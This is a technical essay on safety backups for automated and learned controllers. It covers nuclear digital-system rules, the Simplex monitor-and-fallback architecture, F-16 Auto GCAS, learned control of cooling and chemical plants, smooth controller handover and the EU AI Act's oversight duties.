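Operating experience is a reasonable argument, but it is weak evidence about faults as rare as the gap in the A330's filter. Under the NRC's stricter approach, companies can use it to help show that a software failure is unlikely, but only for systems less important to safety than the reactor trip.

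### What a manual path costs

An independent manual path needs extra switches, cables and displays. The plant has to test and maintain them, and operators have to practise using them. The draft guide also warns that the new connections must not weaken the existing wiring between the control cabinets and the plant's equipment.

More controls also give people more ways to act by mistake, and a control that needs only one quick movement is the easiest to operate accidentally. An accidental reactor trip is safe but expensive. A 1,000-megawatt plant kept off the grid for a day would lose 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth $1.2 million at $50 per megawatt-hour.

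On a spacecraft, a mistaken override could kill the crew. NASA requires a space system to tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator, including one on the ground, without a catastrophe. A designer can meet this requirement by making the operator perform two separate movements, such as lifting a guard and then pressing the switch. The extra movement makes a mistake less likely but slows the operator in an emergency.

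### The case for relaxing the nuclear rules

Companies that want to replace old analogue equipment with digital systems have a reason to want fewer backups, because a separate automatic system costs money, can activate when it shouldn't, and may reduce the overall risk very little. In 2022, the NRC's staff proposed allowing more decisions based on calculated risk, including decisions to leave out the automatic backup. The Commission approved this with edits in 2023. It also lets applicants propose an alternative to the independent manual controls if the plant is equally safe. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, is the only organisation the NRC lists as commenting on the resulting revision of Branch Technical Position 7-19.

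In December 2025, the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adding the 2018 edition of IEEE 603 to the regulations. That edition has a new clause on common-cause failure. The clause's first sentence, which requires designers to address common-cause failures that could defeat a safety function, would be binding. The rest would be guidance, which would still allow the risk calculations approved in 2023.

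The accompanying draft guide, the NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), adds that companies with advanced designs may be able to justify alternatives to parts of the standard. It gives the example of reactors with several passive safety features, which work without pumps or commands. A separate, wider rewrite of NRC rules, which President Trump ordered in May 2025, could change the requirements again.

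Two changes in 2026 continue the move towards rules that fit more kinds of reactor. *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors* (Marshall and Camacho, 2026) reports that in March the NRC unveiled a final rule, Part 53, which creates a separate licensing route for advanced reactors. The Commission had already directed that its policy on digital common-cause failures apply to every licensing route, so a company should not be able to avoid the policy by choosing Part 53. In June, the NRC (2026) issued a guide to using risk calculations when evaluating changes that depart from the design in a plant's safety analysis report.

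The argument for relaxing the rules is strongest for automatic backups on reactors that heat up slowly. If operators have hours to respond, they can do what the backup would have done, and the existing time test allows for that. But a plant without the automatic backup depends more on the operators' switch and independent displays, so slow heating is a poor reason to leave those out too.

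## The Simplex architecture: switching from a learned controller to a trusted one

A manual trip switch can back up a reactor's computers because operators often have minutes to use it. When a neural network steers a car or a robot, a person may have less than a second to intervene. Engineers also can't check in advance how a large network will respond to every possible input. The Simplex architecture pairs such a network with a simpler *fallback controller*, which takes over automatically while there is still time to avoid an accident.

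The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the idea. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that different versions of a program make a system robust, and proposed using simple software to recover from the errors of complex software. The original purpose, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, was to test new controllers on machines where a mistake would be dangerous. A Simplex system has three parts:

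- The high-performance controller does the job well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. In recent designs it is often a neural network.
- The fallback controller may be slow or clumsy, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system safe under stated conditions.
- The monitor checks the system many times a second and determines which controller's commands reach the actuator.

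The monitor therefore cuts off the network's commands automatically but leaves the actuator powered. On the 737 NG, moving only the AUTOPILOT switch likewise left the trim motor powered.

### How early the monitor has to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety rule at that moment. It is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car travelling at 20 m/s, ten metres from a wall, is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because ordinary brakes can't stop the car in time.

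The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller before the system leaves the recoverable states. At each check, it lets the network continue only if the fallback controller could keep the system safe starting from any state reachable by the next check. The system will then still be recoverable at the next check, whatever the network does in between, and the monitor can hand over control if necessary.

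A common way to test the condition is to multiply the time between checks by the fastest rate at which the state can change, and to switch when the system comes within that margin of the boundary. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a method that predicts where the network's current command will take the system in one control period, and switches if that state isn't recoverable. For a car among other moving cars, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a method that calculates every position each car could reach over a short period, and switches if the controlled car's positions overlap with another car's.

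Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle. The fallback controller only brakes, at 5 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the monitor switches.

- Distance covered during the delay: 20 × 0.5 = 10 m
- Distance covered while braking: 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m

The monitor must therefore switch at least 50 m from the obstacle. If it checks ten times a second, the vehicle covers 2 m between checks. If the monitor lets the vehicle through at 51 m, it will be at 49 m by the next check and can no longer stop in time. This raises the limit to 52 m, or to about 53.4 m if the network could accelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s² during that tenth of a second.

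The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it switches back too soon, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which can make the system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* therefore requires the system to stay under one controller for a minimum time, called the dwell time, so that it can settle before the next switch.

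### A distance sensor that reads 15 metres too far

If the vehicle's only distance sensor reads 15 m too far, it shows 50 m when the obstacle is 35 m away. Suppose the network fails and keeps the vehicle at a constant speed. The monitor switches to the trusted controller at a reading of 50 m, and the vehicle covers 10 m before the brakes take effect. It then needs 40 m to stop but has only 25 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

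The vehicle can crash even if the network works perfectly. Suppose the network plans to brake gently, at 2.5 m/s², and stop 5 m short of the obstacle, so it starts braking at a reading of 85 m. At every moment the reading leaves ample room for an emergency stop, so the monitor never switches. But the planned stopping point is actually 10 m beyond the front of the obstacle, and the vehicle hits it at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

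With its own accurate sensor, the monitor would take over about 23 m from the obstacle, with the vehicle moving at about 13 m/s, and stop it in time. A monitor that shares the network's sensor can catch bad decisions when the data is good, but it will miss a decision that is unsafe only because the data is wrong. The original MCAS had the same weakness. Given bad sensor data, its software could have calculated every command correctly and still pushed the nose down.

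A designer could keep the shared sensor and switch at 65 m instead of 50 m, which covers an error of up to 15 m, but the vehicle would then brake more often when it didn't need to. Alternatively, the monitor could use the shorter of the distances measured by two different kinds of sensor, such as a radar and a laser scanner. Overestimating the distance could then cause a crash only if both sensors did it at once.

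The fallback controller in this example doesn't use the distance to the obstacle, because it only brakes. A fallback that steered around the obstacle would rely on the same distance reading as the monitor, so a bad sensor could make both fail.

### Two neural networks on real hardware

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on two physical machines, a balancing pendulum and a small four-wheeled rover. In each, the neural network ran on the same chip as the monitor and the fallback controller, but a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, kept it separate from them. The network's commands reached the motors only through the virtual machine that ran the monitor.

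The pendulum stood upright on a motor-driven arm. The researchers estimated which combinations of angle and speed the fallback controller could recover from. They then reduced the pendulum's state to a single number that was 0 when the pendulum was balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The monitor calculated this number every 2 milliseconds, switched to the fallback controller if the number passed 1, and switched back once it fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards falling, and the fallback controller brought it back to balance.

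The full switching condition requires a prediction of the next state, but the monitor checked only the current one. The team left out the prediction because computing time was short and the estimated region was smaller than the real one, so the pendulum could go slightly past the estimated edge and still recover. This never caused a problem in their tests, but it means the experiment doesn't demonstrate the formal guarantee. The network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period to reply, and the monitor could also switch to the trusted controller if a reply was late.

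The rover drove along a 20-metre corridor using a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The monitor capped its speed at 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and at 1 m/s closer in, and stopped it in the innermost zone. Three tests put the design under stress:

- The researchers drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, to check that the zones left enough room to stop.
- Someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.
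- A simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The rover weaved more, but the monitor limited its speed, and it reached the end without an emergency stop.

The rover's monitor and network used the same LiDAR. It was a good choice over the camera because it measures distance directly and doesn't depend on lighting. Only the network used the camera, and only to find a marker at the end of the corridor, so a camera fault could not mislead the monitor. But a LiDAR that overestimates distance would mislead both the monitor and the network, and none of these tests covers that fault.

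### Letting the monitor use the network's output

A monitor that relies only on simple software often stops the vehicle unnecessarily. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha (2026), try to reduce these stops by letting the monitor use some of the network's output. They tested the design only in simulation.

They started from an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which protects a self-driving car when its network fails to notice an obstacle. A separate program looks for obstacles in the LiDAR data using geometry rather than machine learning. It is certain to detect any obstacle at least kx + b tall, where x is the obstacle's distance and k and b depend on the sensor and the program. This minimum height increases with distance. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 m, the program would be certain to detect a 0.6 m tall obstacle from 50 m away, which is just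 far enough for the car in the earlier example to stop from 20 m/s.

The geometric program can't identify which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake for a car parked safely in the next lane. In the new design, the monitor takes the lane boundaries from the network. The monitor brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away.

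| Simulated test (10 runs of each design) | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network misses an obstacle in the car's lane | Collided in every run | Stopped safely in every run | Stopped safely in every run |
| Network misses an obstacle near the car's lane | Finished every run | Finished 1 run in 10 | Finished 7 runs in 10 |

The network finished in about 10.5 seconds, while the other two designs each took just over 15. In a separate simulator, the researchers tested communication in the other direction, with the monitor sending the obstacle's location to the planning software before braking. The car then got past the obstacle on its own in 29 of 39 runs.

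Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor can use lane information without weakening its protection against missed obstacles, provided the lane information is correct. They rule out data from any step that feeds the network's obstacle detector, because an error in that step could mislead both the detector and the monitor. They accept lane detection because the lane detector and the obstacle detector don't use each other's output.

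That kind of independence is narrower than the kind that matters on the road. In the test system, one end-to-end driving model produced both the obstacle detections and the lane boundaries from the same camera and LiDAR data. Glare or an unfamiliar road surface might therefore cause it to miss an obstacle and misplace the lane at the same time, a common-cause failure.

Their own formulas show how much this could matter. Suppose both detectors fail. Let a lane error cause an accident 20 percent of the time and a missed obstacle 90 percent of the time, and let the lane error mislead the monitor half the time. These figures are illustrative. The chance of an accident is then:

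- network alone: 0.2 + 0.9 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 92 percent
- Perception Simplex: 20 percent
- Synergistic Simplex: 0.2 + (0.9 × 0.5) − (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5) = 56 percent

The paper calls the added risk marginal, but with these numbers it is nearly three times as high as under Perception Simplex. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the two detectors fail together, which the tests don't measure. The analysis also assumes that the sensors work and obstacles don't move, although its guarantee still applies to an obstacle moving away.

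### Two fallback controllers instead of one

A single fallback controller has to be cautious enough to recover from a wide range of states, which usually makes it slow. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, gave two fallback controllers to a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. One drove at up to 1 m/s and could recover from a wider range of positions, while the other drove at up to 1.5 m/s and returned to the path faster. The monitor let the main controller continue if either fallback could recover from the predicted state.

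The researchers deliberately made the main controller faulty and tested the system in three stages. In the first, an idealised simulation, they reversed the controller's steering commands for three seconds. They then used a more realistic simulator, which included wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally the physical robot. The table shows how far the robot strayed from its path in the worst run.

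| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Idealised simulation | Realistic simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | Not tested | 0.89 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In the idealised simulation, predicting one step ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs, as expected from the theory. With the same rule, the physical robot strayed more than 11 m. The proof was correct for the modelled robot, but it didn't account for a real robot's slipping and delayed response. The braking example has the same weakness. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 60 m to stop, so if the monitor switches at 50 m, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

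The team dealt with this by making the monitor predict further ahead, and only the 0.75-second prediction kept the robot within the limit in every configuration. This is a reasonable fix, but the margin now comes from experiments rather than the proof, so a heavier load or slippery pavement might require a longer prediction. The researchers suggest including slip and delays in the original calculation, which would be a better solution.

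The second fallback controller helped only slightly. In the idealised simulation with both fallback controllers, the robot was on average 0.44 m from the path when the monitor took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 m with each one alone, so the main controller could let the robot drift a few centimetres further. On the physical robot, predicting 0.5 seconds ahead kept it within 1 m of the path with either fallback controller alone, but not with both, because the monitor sometimes switched directly to the faster controller during a recovery.

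Finally, a neural network trained on recordings of a human driver controlled the physical robot on an urban track. With the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path in all three runs. The monitor intervened about once per run, for at most about a second. Three runs are too few to show how the system would handle a rare failure.

### What the guarantee depends on

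The monitor and the fallback controller must run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if both run in every control cycle, and that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. On Nesti and colleagues' machines, every command passed through the virtual machine that ran the monitor, so a crash there could have stopped both controllers from moving the motors. A hypervisor can keep an attacker who takes over the network from reaching the monitor, but it can't protect the monitor if the shared chip fails.

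The guarantee also covers only the dangers that the designers programmed the monitor to check for. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car whose planner sometimes skipped a required checkpoint, entered a forbidden area or used up its budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these errors in 108 runs, and the car completed its mission 44 percent of the time, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised the completion rate to 73 percent, but it needed the mission's rules written in a form that a program could check.

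Even a fallback controller that works as designed may not leave the system safe. Most of the road and rover designs fall back on braking, which is sensible in an empty corridor but less sensible on a motorway with a lorry close behind. In an aircraft, the fallback controller has to keep the plane flying until a person or another system can take over.

ASTM International's standard F3269 covers this kind of design for aircraft. ASTM published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. It describes a system with an untrusted "complex function", a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that handles the data they use. This approach is called run-time assurance because it protects the machine during operation instead of relying on proof beforehand that the complex function is safe. Following the standard isn't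 enough to get permission to fly, because the aviation authority must still accept the evidence for the particular aircraft.

Engineers disagree about where that evidence should come from. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that puts most of the effort into verifying the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback controller. Another does not assume that the fallback controller is safe. The system calculates safe paths as it runs and keeps the latest one ready, so it can always return to a path it has already checked. Engineers then don't have to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe in every situation, but the system's predictions must be accurate and finished in time.

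*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. It also recommends that these models help with perception and planning but not control the machine directly. Simplex works best when the monitor has a clear, measurable limit to check, such as a stopping distance, so keeping the large model away from the actuators makes monitoring easier.

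### Where the operator fits

Most of these designs switch between two automated controllers without involving a person. The rover is a partial exception, because a human operator has to acknowledge an emergency stop before the network can drive again. Like the reset on a factory emergency stop, this prevents the rover from restarting by itself, but it gives the operator no way to steer.

If a person were the fallback controller, the monitor would usually have to switch much earlier. If a driver needs two seconds to take over, the vehicle in the braking example travels another 40 m, so the monitor has to switch at 90 m instead of 50 m. At 90 m most of the network's decisions still look harmless, so the driver would receive many unnecessary alarms and might start to ignore them. It is better for an automatic fallback controller to act first and for the person to take over once the machine is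 stable.

The manual controls should then connect after the monitor's switch, as the nuclear guidance requires for reactors. If a steering wheel sends its signal through the monitor, the fallback controller can override the driver, and a crashed monitor would also disable the wheel.

### Taking control from an F-16 pilot

On the F-16 fighter, the pilot has the role that the neural network has in the designs above. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) monitors the flight and takes the controls if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force introduced it on the Block 40 and Block 50 versions of the aircraft in 2014, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* traces the system to nearly three decades of research with AFRL and NASA, with flight tests starting in 2009.

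The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow during an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It acts when waiting any longer would leave too little room to recover, which is the Simplex switching condition applied to ground collision. It then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls the nose up.

The calculation for a dive is similar to the one for braking. Suppose an aircraft is in a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s, takes one second to roll upright and then pulls 5 g. It loses 100 m of height during the roll and about 134 m during the pull-up, so the system has to start the recovery at least 234 m above flat ground. In a 60-degree dive, it would have to start at about 670 m.

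Starting a recovery too early would also be a problem. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would have a reason to switch off a system that interrupted them when they did. Auto GCAS interferes less because it waits until a recovery is nearly too late, but it therefore depends more on an accurate map and on the aircraft performing as predicted.

According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. AFRL attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. It estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these deaths, which would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. AFRL helped develop the system, so an independent check would be useful, but the rescues are stronger evidence than any of the robot experiments. The rescue count doesn't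 measure how often the system pulled up unnecessarily.

At least one of the rescued pilots was unconscious, so no warning could have helped. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how the pilot, who was from an allied country, lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the aircraft upright. It was the fourth confirmed save, according to Jackman (2016) in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*. In 2001, a test pilot and a photographer died in an F-16 without the system, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The commander of the test pilot's former squadron said an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

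Defence Blog notes that Auto GCAS acts without pilot input but that the pilot can override it to stop the manoeuvre. On the F-16, the pilot normally does this with the paddle switch on the control stick, which also interrupts the autopilot. If the pilot does nothing, control returns to them when the recovery ends, so an unconscious pilot gets the full manoeuvre and a little more time to wake up.

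With an override, a pilot who is disoriented in cloud could believe that the aircraft is climbing and cancel a correct recovery. But the pilot may also be the only one able to see that the map or the aircraft's calculated position is wrong, or that another aircraft is directly above. Requiring the pilot to press a switch deliberately is a good compromise, because a limp hand resting on the stick shouldn't cancel the recovery, while a pilot who can see that the system is wrong can stop it at once.

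Auto GCAS also avoids much of the shared-sensor problem. The pilot judges height mainly by eye and from the instruments, while the system uses a map and a calculated position, so a misleading view outside doesn't affect both. Unlike MCAS, when Auto GCAS acts on bad data, it usually moves the aircraft away from the ground, and only for a few seconds. A false pull-up can still be dangerous, for example in close formation, but the stick still works and the pilot can quickly take control with it.

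## Learned controllers in cooling and chemical plants

Auto GCAS has only seconds to prevent a crash, but the water temperature in a large cooling plant changes over minutes. Engineers can therefore add a learned controller to such a plant and keep the older controls as a backup. Google has done this in its own data centres and, with the building-management company Trane, at two commercial sites. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has done it at a chemical plant. When the learned controller stops at the data centres or commercial sites, conventional automation takes over. At the chemical plant, operators had been setting the valves by hand, so they would probably take over.

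### How a learned controller fits into an existing plant

A cooling plant usually has two layers of conventional control. Local controllers each hold one quantity, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller, at a target value, the set point. Above them, a program of fixed rules chooses the set points and decides which machines run. A learned controller takes over the choices of that program:

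1. Sensors send their readings to the learned controller.
2. The learned controller predicts the effects of many possible combinations of set points and proposes one.
3. The plant's existing control system checks the proposal against its own limits and applies it if it passes.
4. The local controllers move valves, pumps and fans to reach the new set points.

If the learned controller stops proposing set points, the local controllers can hold the last ones for a while. Failure matters sooner when a learned controller sets valve positions directly, because a valve left at its last position doesn't respond when the weather or the load changes.

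### Google's data centres

From 2016, an algorithm recommended changes to the cooling equipment in Google's data centers, and staff decided whether to make them. This saved around 40 percent of the energy used for cooling, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Staff found the recommendations laborious to carry out, so in 2017 Google began letting the algorithm apply them itself. Google announced the change in August 2018.

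*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cooling system controlled from the cloud. Every five minutes, a cloud program takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use. The program discards actions with low confidence estimates and any that break the data-centre operators' limits. The local control system then checks the chosen action against a separate set of limits. If both checks use the same temperature sensors, a sensor that reads too low could cause both to accept an unsafe action.

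If the learned controller breaks a safety limit, the system automatically falls back to a neutral state. Operators' commands take priority over the algorithm's. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules then run the cooling. Gamble and Gao give no figures for the limits.

Google reported that energy savings under direct control rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. It had kept the algorithm within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. The figures are Google's own and use past performance as the baseline, so other changes at the sites could explain part of the gain. They are also eight years old and can't show what controls Google's data centres in 2026.

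*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work best. To confirm it, the survey requires a public primary source that rules out predictive control, a different technique. Google's engineers have since described their building controller as reinforcement learning and said its core algorithm is similar to the data-centre system's. This is some evidence that the data-centre system uses reinforcement learning too, though the label makes little difference to an operator who has to stop the system.

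### Two sites with conventional control every other day

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give much more detail about that building controller, BCOOLER. Google, its AI company DeepMind and Trane tested it on a university campus and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose 12 values, each within a fixed range. At one site the ranges included:

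- 40 to 52°F (about 4 to 11°C) for the water temperature of each chiller
- 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute for the flow of condenser water, which carries heat to the cooling towers
- none to three chillers running

Fixed rules, rather than the neural networks, set the number of chillers to run. A chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once in two hours, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

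BCOOLER had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. It could always meet the action limits because it discarded any action outside them. It could only predict the readings, using ten neural networks. It averaged their predictions, added one standard deviation (a measure of how much the networks disagreed), and rejected the action if the total exceeded the limit.

Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, adding it to the prediction gives 44.8°F and BCOOLER allows the action, but if it is 0.7°F, the total is 45.2°F and BCOOLER rejects it. If the prediction errors are normally distributed with that standard deviation, an action whose total is exactly 45°F has about a 16 percent chance of breaking the limit. That may be acceptable for comfort in a shopping centre, but it would be far too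 high for a limit that protects people from injury.

BCOOLER also experimented on the live plant. In 5 percent of its decisions, or about 14 a day, it favoured promising actions with uncertain results. These actions still had to stay within the limits.

The conventional program ran the plant by default. The building's control system ignored BCOOLER's recommendations until an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the conventional program automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or produced no action. Trane and the researchers could each disable BCOOLER by hand if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

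BCOOLER sometimes produced no action because the limits contradicted each other. The facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable when they saw it, but had never had to write down every rule in advance. An automatic exit therefore didn't always mean that the plant was in danger. The conventional program also broke some of the limits at times, so switching to it didn't guarantee that the plant would meet them.

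BCOOLER learned to compensate for a badly calibrated sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, so BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F, the warmest allowed. If a technician corrects the chiller's thermometer, the same set point produces water at 47°F, 2°F over the limit. BCOOLER retrained every day, but one day supplies only about 3 percent of a month's data, so it might need several days to adjust. The thermometer in the main pipe should reveal the error sooner, if it is accurate.

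Each test lasted three months, and the researchers alternated daily between BCOOLER and the conventional program. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the mixed-use building, and it stayed within the limits about as often. This comparison is fairer than Google's data-centre figures, although the companies ran the tests themselves. Alternating also meant that the conventional program, the fallback, ran every other day, so staff would soon have noticed if it had stopped working. The researchers excluded the two hours after each change of controller, so the savings don't account for any extra energy used just after a switch.

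In March 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still relied on these two tests as its evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and noted that they were not a broad, lasting rollout.

### A distillation column that people ran by hand

Yokogawa's controller directly sets the valves on a distillation column at a plant then owned by the Japanese chemical company JSR. The column separates two substances with similar boiling points. Running it requires keeping the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow can upset the balance. According to Yokogawa (2022), conventional controllers could not do this, so experienced operators judged the valve positions and entered them by hand.

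Yokogawa trained its controller on a simulation of the plant. Engineers checked its decisions against past and then live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. It then controlled the real column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. It sent its commands through the plant's existing control system, and the plant kept its emergency shutdown equipment and its interlocks, which block operations unless certain conditions hold.

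The plant, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in March 2023 after almost a year of use. Yokogawa (2023) reported no problems during that time and 40 percent less steam than under manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to keep the liquid at the right level, not the whole plant's consumption. IoT Analytics, a research firm, searched public sources and found no earlier adoption of this kind, but its search did not test the reported performance. The 2023 announcement also does not show whether the controller is still running in 2026.

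| | Google data centres (announced 2018) | BCOOLER (2022) | Yokogawa column (2022–2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learned controller sets | Cooling equipment, through the local control system | Set points, and which equipment runs | Valve positions |
| Limits on its output | Two sets of limits, no figures given | Fixed ranges and 59 limits on actions | Existing interlocks, no figures given |
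| Automatic exit | When it breaks a safety limit | When it breaks a limit by too much or produces no action | Not stated |
| What the operator does | Leaves AI control mode or overrides it | Disables AI control, with a switch to enable it again | Not stated, though the companies planned responses to a malfunction |
| What runs afterwards | Conventional rules | Conventional program | Existing control system, probably with valves set by hand |

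### Changing controllers without moving the valve

When one controller replaces another, the valve can jump to a new position. Gamble and Gao list a smooth transfer among Google's safety mechanisms but don't describe the method. In a conventional proportional-integral (PI) controller, engineers can prevent the jump with simple arithmetic.

A PI controller adds two terms. The proportional term is a fixed gain multiplied by the current error, which is the gap between the set point and the reading. The integral term builds up from past errors and keeps the valve open by the right amount once the error is zero.

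Output = gain × error + integral term

Suppose the learned controller is holding a valve 62 percent open. The idle PI controller has a gain of 2, the error is 3, and an integral term of 34 remains from the last time the PI controller ran. Its output is therefore 2 × 3 + 34 = 40 percent. If a switch simply connects the PI controller to the valve, the valve closes by 22 percentage points.

To prevent this, the idle controller keeps recalculating its integral term from the live output:

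Integral term = live output − gain × error = 62 − (2 × 3) = 56

Its own output is now 6 + 56 = 62 percent, so the switch does not move the valve. It has to repeat the calculation continually because the valve position and the error change.

| Learned controller's output | Error | Gain × error | Integral term | Idle controller's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 3 | 6 | 56 | 62% |
| 65% | 2 | 4 | 61 | 65% |
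| 58% | 4 | 8 | 50 | 58% |

After the switch, the PI controller corrects the remaining error gradually. Its integral time sets how fast the integral term builds up. With a gain of 2 and an integral time of 10 minutes, an error of 3 moves the valve by 2 × 3 ÷ 10 = 0.6 points a minute.

The idle controller must track the command that actually reaches the valve. Suppose the learned controller outputs 70 percent, but a limit on its commands holds the valve at 62. If the idle controller tracks the 70, its integral term is 64 and its output is 70, so the valve jumps 8 points at the switch. A hand control should also start from 62 percent, regardless of where an operator last left it.

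A smooth transfer is less helpful when the learned controller has already put the valve in the wrong place. If the learned controller has opened the valve to 95 percent, the conventional controller starts from 95 too. If the plant needs the valve at 40 percent and the conventional controller closes it by 5 points a minute, the correction takes 11 minutes. China Airlines 140's autopilot also disconnected smoothly, and left the stabilizer 7 degrees from where it had started. Restricting how far the learned controller can move the valve reduces this problem. Near a safety limit, an interlock should move the valve at once, even though this makes its position jump.

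### Can operators still run the plant by hand?

In the data centres and at Trane's two sites, conventional rules can run the cooling after a transfer. The distillation column depends more on people, because conventional automation had never been able to control it. Yokogawa says one benefit of the system is that experienced operators no longer have to control the column around the clock. ENEOS Materials welcomed the system partly because experienced operators are retiring, so in a few years the people on shift may never have run the column by hand.

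Aviation offers some experimental evidence. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments.

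This suggests that an operator of the column could still adjust a valve competently but might be slow to spot a false reading or anticipate the effect of rain. Plant operators could well do worse than the pilots, who regularly take off and land by hand. The facility managers struggled to write down their rules for BCOOLER, which also suggests that much of an operator's knowledge comes from experience, so a written procedure won't replace all of it.

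Operators can also learn from automation. Google's operators reported that they had learned better methods from the recommendation system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they were carrying out the recommendations themselves at the time, and they lost that practice when the system began controlling the cooling directly.

Regular practice need not cost much. Suppose each of five shift teams runs the column by hand for one eight-hour shift every 30 days, or 5 shifts out of 90 in total. If the learned controller uses 40 percent less steam than hand control, hand control uses about 67 percent more than the controller, so practice would raise total steam use by about 4 percent. Off-standard product made during these shifts would add to the cost. Operators could also train on Yokogawa's plant simulation, where they could practise with failed sensors without risking the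 real column.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

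These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example as safety components of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. It is debatable whether daily retraining like BCOOLER's would count as such a change.

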